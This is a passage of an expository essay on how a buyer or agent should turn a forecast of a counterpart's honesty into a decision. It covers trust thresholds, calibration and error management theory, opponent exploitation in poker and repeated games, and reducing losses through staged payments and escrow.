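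A wrong belief leads to a wrong choice only if the threshold lies between the belief and the true rate. The expected cost of that choice is (G + L) times the distance between the threshold and the true rate. With these numbers, the suspicious buyer chooses wrongly if L is between about 0.7 and 2.3 times G, and the trusting buyer if L is between about 2.3 and 9 times G. Outside these ranges, both buyers choose correctly.

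### Keeping caution out of the forecast

The threshold already rises with L, so a cautious buyer that also lowers its forecast when betrayal would be expensive counts the same danger twice.

Lowering a forecast for safety also causes trouble when the buyer uses it for several decisions. If the base rate is the same for a €10 pump and a €1,000 bicycle, a forecast of 0.7 gives the right answer for both. Lowering it to 0.4 to protect the buyer in the bicycle deal may make the buyer refuse the pump.

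The buyer also needs an accurate starting estimate to make good use of evidence. Suppose L is 4G, so the buyer should buy only if the odds that the seller is honest are at least 4:1. A buyer who starts from the correct odds of 7:3 and then sees the bicycle's repair record, which doubles them, reaches 14:3 and should buy. A buyer who starts from a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2:3, would need three equally favourable signs. If this buyer lowered its estimate as a safety margin, it turns down a good deal because it has counted the risk of loss twice, since the 4:1 threshold already allows for it.

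Exploiters who seek out trusting agents lower the calibrated forecast for the sellers who make contact, but they leave the threshold unchanged.

### When a biased belief can do the work of a threshold

Some agents may be unable to separate their forecasts from their caution. Suppose a buyer always pays when it thinks honesty is more likely than not, whatever the stakes. If L is 4G and the base rate is 0.7, this buyer would choose best with a prior of 0.37. This prior is equivalent to odds of 7:12, which are the true odds of 7:3 divided by four. Using it has the same effect as keeping the true odds and paying only when they exceed 4:1. The two methods lead to the same choices after any further evidence, because evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor.

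Error management theory, from evolutionary psychology, explains biased beliefs in this way. If one type of mistake has regularly done more harm than the other, a tendency towards the less harmful mistake can be more useful than accuracy. In the summary quoted in Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe the underestimation of strangers as a possible case of "better safe than sorry".

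The theory does not always favour suspicion. If L is only a quarter of G, the buyer who ignores the stakes needs a prior of 0.90 to choose well. The theory therefore explains widespread pessimism only if people usually lost more by misplacing trust than by missing opportunities.

In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, a player could gain or lose the same €7.50, so the stakes gave no reason for a bias. People might have brought a bias from more dangerous situations, but it was not a fixed safeguard, because full feedback removed most of it within 56 decisions. Selective feedback may be how such a bias arises during a person's life, while error management would explain why it could have been useful. Fetchenhauer and colleagues do not treat the two as rival explanations.

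Language models have a similar difficulty turning forecasts into choices, as in the repeated games that Sobotka and colleagues studied. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) found that the now outdated Llama-2-70B chose easily exploitable strategies when simply asked for a move. Asking it first to explain what its opponent would probably do did not solve the problem.

They then used an ordinary program to make the choice. The program gave the model the opponent's likely play, collected the model's suggested replies, and simulated the game to find which reply scored best. This produced stronger and less exploitable strategies. In the bicycle sale, a developer could similarly have the model estimate the chance of honesty and use a line of code to compare it with L/(G + L). The developer would then not need to make the model suspicious.

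A bias can also be useful if the counterpart can see it. Suppose 50% of sellers cooperate with a buyer who opens with an accusation and 70% with one who opens politely, and the threshold for paying is 0.6. The accusing buyer forecasts 0.5 and declines, while the polite buyer forecasts 0.7, pays, and gains 0.25G on average. Both buyers are perfectly calibrated, so an agent can't choose between the openings on calibration alone. It has to forecast the seller's response to each opening and compare the expected payoffs.

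An agent can be polite without being credulous if it can hide its expectations. If it can't, for example because the seller can read its reasoning, it may do better with a trusting prior. But a seller who can see that the agent will overlook a first offence may also be more inclined to commit one.

### Trust and income

So far each deal has been all or nothing, but in *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso model an investor who can choose how much to risk. An honest partner returns a share of what the investment produces, and a cheat keeps everything. An investor who believes partners are more honest puts in more money, but each additional euro produces less than the one before.

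For example, suppose an investor has €100, and an honest partner returns 20 times the square root of the amount invested. An investor who believes that a share t of partners are honest maximises their expected income by investing 100 × t² euros. If 70% of partners are in fact honest, the results are:

| Belief | Amount invested | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | €16 | €140 |
| 0.7 | €49 | €149 |
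| 0.9 | €81 | €145 |

Every error costs money here because any change in belief changes the investment. With this return, the cost in euros is 100 times the squared gap between belief and base rate, and that squared gap is the Brier score's penalty for poor calibration. In the general model too, average income is highest when the belief equals the true share of honest partners.

Butler, Giuliano and Guiso compared this with the European Social Survey, which asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how far most people can be trusted. Their main analysis covered 102,298 people in 32 countries and controlled for education, age, employment, attitudes to risk and other factors. Household income was highest among people who answered 7. It was 7.3% lower among those who answered 10 and 14% lower among those who answered 1, a difference about as large as the one associated with a college degree.

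People at 1 were also twice as far from the peak as people at 10, and the income lost per step away from the peak is nearly the same on both sides, so these figures do not show that suspicion is the costlier error.

Income peaked at a level of trust higher than most people's. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso estimate that in a country where the average answer is 5, an answer of 6.7 maximises income. This fits the evidence that people are typically too pessimistic about strangers. However, someone who answers 6.7 isn't necessarily predicting that 67% of people are honest, so we can't tell directly from the survey whether the highest earners were well calibrated.

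They also consider whether high income makes people trusting. That could explain why income rises up to a trust level of 7, but not why it falls afterwards. The fall is steepest between 9 and 10, where few people in most countries place themselves. In Sweden, where many do, income peaked at 9 and was about 7.7% lower at 10.

The survey also asked whether people had been cheated in the past five years by a bank, a food seller, a seller of second-hand goods, or a tradesperson such as a plumber or mechanic. Being cheated makes people less trusting, so simply comparing more and less trusting people would be misleading. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso therefore relied on the fact that trust tends to persist from one generation to the next, and estimated that more trusting people are more likely to be cheated in all four kinds of dealings.

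### What learning is worth

In repeated dealings, the first transaction also provides information. Suppose honest sellers always deliver, dishonest ones never do, and the buyer could make up to N purchases from the same seller. Paying once and continuing only if the goods arrive is worth p × N × G − (1 − p) × L, so the threshold falls to

L / (L + N × G)

If L is 4G, the threshold is 0.80 for a single purchase, 0.44 for five, 0.29 for ten and 0.17 for twenty. The suspicious buyer should therefore pay if it expects to make more than six purchases, even if its estimate stays at 0.4. The calculation fails if dishonest sellers behave well at first.

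Learning about a whole population works the same way, but more slowly. The buyer whose prior counts one good deal and three bad ones refused every seller because it considered only the next deal. Each deal would gain or lose it €100, so it would expect to lose €500 on ten trial purchases from different sellers. It would then buy regularly only if the results raised its estimated chance of a good deal above 0.5. Averaged over all the results it considers possible, it would gain €1.75 per later seller. The trials therefore pay if the buyer expects to meet at least 286 more sellers after them.

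If the buyer could learn as much from orders a tenth of the size, the trials would cost €50, and the buyer would recover that money after 29 more sellers. So even a suspicious agent can have good reason to collect evidence that it would otherwise miss because of selective feedback.

*BL-WoLF*, a paper on learning with limited losses, points out that fast learning often requires disastrous short-term results, while slow learning may let small losses add up to large ones. In some games no compromise between the two is fully satisfactory. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, cite the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where no algorithm can guarantee the best response to a counterpart that may either always cooperate or play grim trigger. The only way to tell these two strategies apart is to defect, and grim trigger responds to a defection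 by defecting forever.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong opponent model

Researchers who build poker programs have developed ways to use a forecast while limiting the losses if it is wrong. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, and in such games an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit a predicted weakness could do worse. Its exploitability is how far its average result falls below the value of the game against the most damaging opponent.

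Suppose an agent plays matching pennies for €1 a round, trying to match, and predicts that its opponent will play heads 70% of the time. If the prediction is right, always playing heads earns an average of €0.40 per round. If the opponent switches to always playing tails, the same strategy loses €1 per round. Choosing by coin toss earns zero on average against any opponent.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the restricted Nash response for such situations. This method assumes that the opponent follows the agent's model with probability p and otherwise plays freely, then calculates an equilibrium of the modified game. The agent plays an ordinary equilibrium when p is 0 and the best response to its model when p is 1. In matching pennies, the agent switches from tossing the coin to always showing heads when p exceeds 1/(0.40 + 1), or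 0.71. This is the trust threshold again, with a gain of 0.40 and a loss of 1, but here the agent is deciding whether to trust its own model, and relying on a prediction of weakness can be as risky as relying on a prediction of kindness.

In more complicated games, the agent can often choose a response between these extremes that keeps much of the gain at little risk. Johanson and colleagues proved that each restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any strategy with the same or lower exploitability. They tested the method in Texas Hold'em, including against a weak program called A60. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750:

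| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against eight programs | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The best response won nearly four times as much as the restricted one against the opponent it was designed for, but lost to every other program. The restricted response had much smaller losses against those other programs.

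The method leaves open how to choose p. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) let the user set a limit on the expected loss instead. Their program models the opponent from statistically reliable departures from equilibrium, calculates a restricted response, and works out how much the most damaging opponent could win against that strategy. It plays the strategy only if this amount is within the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the limit.

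Against one opponent in a small poker game, a restricted response with p at 0.5 gained 46% as much as the best response and was only 6% as exploitable. Choosing at random between the best response and an equilibrium strategy is much less safe. With the same model and p, it could lose up to 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's program.

In safe exploitation, an agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and tallies the opponent's "gifts", the agent's expected gains from opponent moves that are mistakes even against equilibrium play. The agent may then risk up to that total. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) developed this approach in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* after earlier suggesting that it was impossible, and Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

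Suppose the opponent in matching pennies can also pass, which costs it €0.20. An agent that tosses a coin averages zero against heads or tails, so each pass is a gift of €0.20. After five passes the tally is €1, and the agent can afford to risk it on one round by showing heads instead of tossing the coin. If the opponent shows tails, the tally returns to zero and the agent goes back to tossing the coin. If the opponent shows heads, the tally rises to €2.

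Without the option to pass, an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time gives no gifts, because tossing a coin averages zero against any mixture of heads and tails. Even after a thousand rounds of correct predictions, the agent would not be allowed to profit from them.

An earlier method, safe policy selection, would let the agent take some risk anyway. The version described in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) adds 1/n to the tally in round n. These additions total about 5.2 over 100 rounds, an average of 0.05 per round, and the average shrinks towards zero as play continues. Jeary and Turrini point out that the method's safety guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

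The methods therefore promise different things:

| Method | Guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game |
|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response | The highest gain against the model for its level of exploitability, but no limit chosen in advance |
| Li and Huang's check | An expected result never further below the game's value than the chosen limit |
| Safe exploitation | At least the game's value in expectation over the whole match |

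All of these guarantees hold only on average, so an agent can still lose through bad luck. The last two also require calculations that are impractical for very large games. Jeary and Turrini's own version does not require an exact equilibrium, and guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the worst case of the strategy it started with.

A safety limit also restricts what an agent can learn. In poker, a player who folds doesn't reveal their cards, so watching more hands may never show whether they fold strong cards or weak ones. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) calculates how often an agent can steer play towards a situation that reveals the cards while keeping its expected loss within a given limit. Raising that limit makes such situations more frequent, but with diminishing returns. All else equal, doubling their frequency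 roughly halves the number of hands needed for a given margin of error, and halving the margin of error requires about four times as many hands.

Over a million simulated hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, Guo's method raised the gain it could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692. An agent can therefore overcome selective feedback with limited losses, at least in a game whose rules and payoffs it knows completely.

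### Why these guarantees weaken in negotiation

Negotiation is rarely zero-sum. Both sides usually prefer some agreement to none, and a counterpart seeking its own profit is not trying to harm the agent as much as possible. *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states that its argument for worst-case play does not extend to other games or to more than two players.

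Damer and Gini describe several ways in which the poker methods then fail. For example, the result an agent can guarantee may be worse than what it would get in any equilibrium. In the bicycle sale, the buyer can guarantee only a gain of zero, by walking away. An agent that guarantees its owner at least this value could still refuse every offer, or pay €199 for a bicycle worth €200.

The limit on risk can also have no effect. Suppose the seller can have the buyer's account closed, whatever the buyer does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so a rule that compares worst cases would let the buyer rely completely on its prediction.

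Caution can remove the gains from cooperation. In Damer and Gini's version of the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each choose a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number in points, and if the numbers differ, the player who chose the lower one gets an extra point and the other loses one. Choosing 1 guarantees at least one point, while any other choice could earn zero. In their simulations against a counterpart that knew the agent's strategy and replied in its own interest, safe policy selection gradually fell to the lowest payoff, and the restricted Nash response fell to it quickly. But an agent that openly commits to 10 gets at least 8 points against such a counterpart, because the counterpart's best replies are 9 and 10.

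Damer and Gini's alternative treats selfish and hostile counterparts differently. The agent assigns some probability to its prediction and the rest to a counterpart that sees the agent's strategy and responds selfishly. It also limits how much it can lose to a hostile counterpart. In one game, following the prediction fully gained 0.8 points if the prediction was right and lost 1.2 against a selfish counterpart. The agent followed it fully only when the prediction's probability exceeded the trust threshold, which here is 1.2/(0.8 + 1.2), or 0.6.

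This method did well in the Traveller's Dilemma, but in a different game an agent using it reacted slowly to a counterpart that changed its behaviour after 50 rounds. The first 50 rounds had made the agent confident and given it a large allowance for risk. A seller who builds a good record before cheating would benefit from the same weakness.

An agent can also suffer because it predicts its counterpart correctly. DiGiovanni and Tewari use the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or insists. If only one yields, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If both insist, both get nothing. A player who correctly predicts that the other will always insist does best by yielding, and gets 0.25 every time. If they took turns yielding, each would average 0.625. A seller who knows that a buyer always takes the best deal available has a reason to refuse to compromise, and predicting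 the seller more accurately won't protect the buyer.

Their algorithm, LAFF, starts with the approach that would earn the most if the counterpart were of the right kind, and moves to less promising ones if the results disappoint. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a strategy that enforces a fair outcome by punishing deviations. They proved that, against several classes of counterpart, its average shortfall from the benchmark for that class shrinks towards zero, and that exploiters keep losing out. Starting optimistically is safe here because the punishment is credible and both players know all the payoffs. Negotiators who don't know each other's reservation prices would find it much harder to agree on what is fair or to recognise exploitation.

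### Lowering the loss

A buyer can often change the terms of a deal so that the decision depends less on their forecast. Suppose the buyer values a bicycle at €200 and the seller wants €150 in advance. The buyer would gain €50 if the seller is honest and lose €150 if the seller never delivers, so the probability of honesty must be above 0.75 for the buyer to expect a gain. If 70% of sellers are honest, the buyer loses an average of €10 per purchase.

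The table compares this with three other arrangements. In the first, the buyer pays half in advance and half on delivery. In the second, the buyer pays in full after a €10 inspection that always passes an honest seller's bicycle and catches 80% of frauds. In the third, an escrow service charges the buyer €5 to hold the payment until the bicycle arrives.

| Arrangement | Gain if the seller is honest | Average loss if not | Threshold | Average result at a base rate of 0.7 |
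|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment in advance | €50 | €150 | 0.75 | −€10 |
| Half in advance | €50 | €75 | 0.60 | +€12.50 |
| Inspection first | €40 | €40 | 0.50 | +€16 |
| Escrow | €45 | €5 | 0.10 | +€30 |

With full payment in advance, a buyer who thinks the seller will cooperate with probability 0.9 pays, and one who puts it at 0.4 does not. With escrow, both should buy, although they still disagree about the seller. Escrow costs €5 and makes the accuracy of the prior almost irrelevant to this decision.

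Each arrangement has weaknesses. Paying half on delivery exposes the seller to a buyer who never pays the rest. An inspection helps only with faults the inspector can find, and only if the seller then hands over the same bicycle. Escrow protects against non-delivery, but not against a hidden crack the buyer discovers after releasing the money. It also requires the buyer to trust the escrow service, which a cheat may have set up.

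Staged payments can also change the seller's incentives. Suppose the buyer is a dealer who wants a bicycle every month, and the seller's minimum is €120, so each honest sale at €150 earns the seller €30. A seller paid in full in advance can keep €150 by not delivering. If the dealer stops buying after being cheated, honesty earns the seller more only if it expects at least five more sales after this one. With four, honesty and cheating earn the same. If the dealer pays half in advance, cheating earns €75, and two more sales are enough to make honesty the better choice. The dealer can therefore safely pay more in advance while the seller expects a long relationship, but should reduce the advance as the end approaches, even if the seller has delivered every time.
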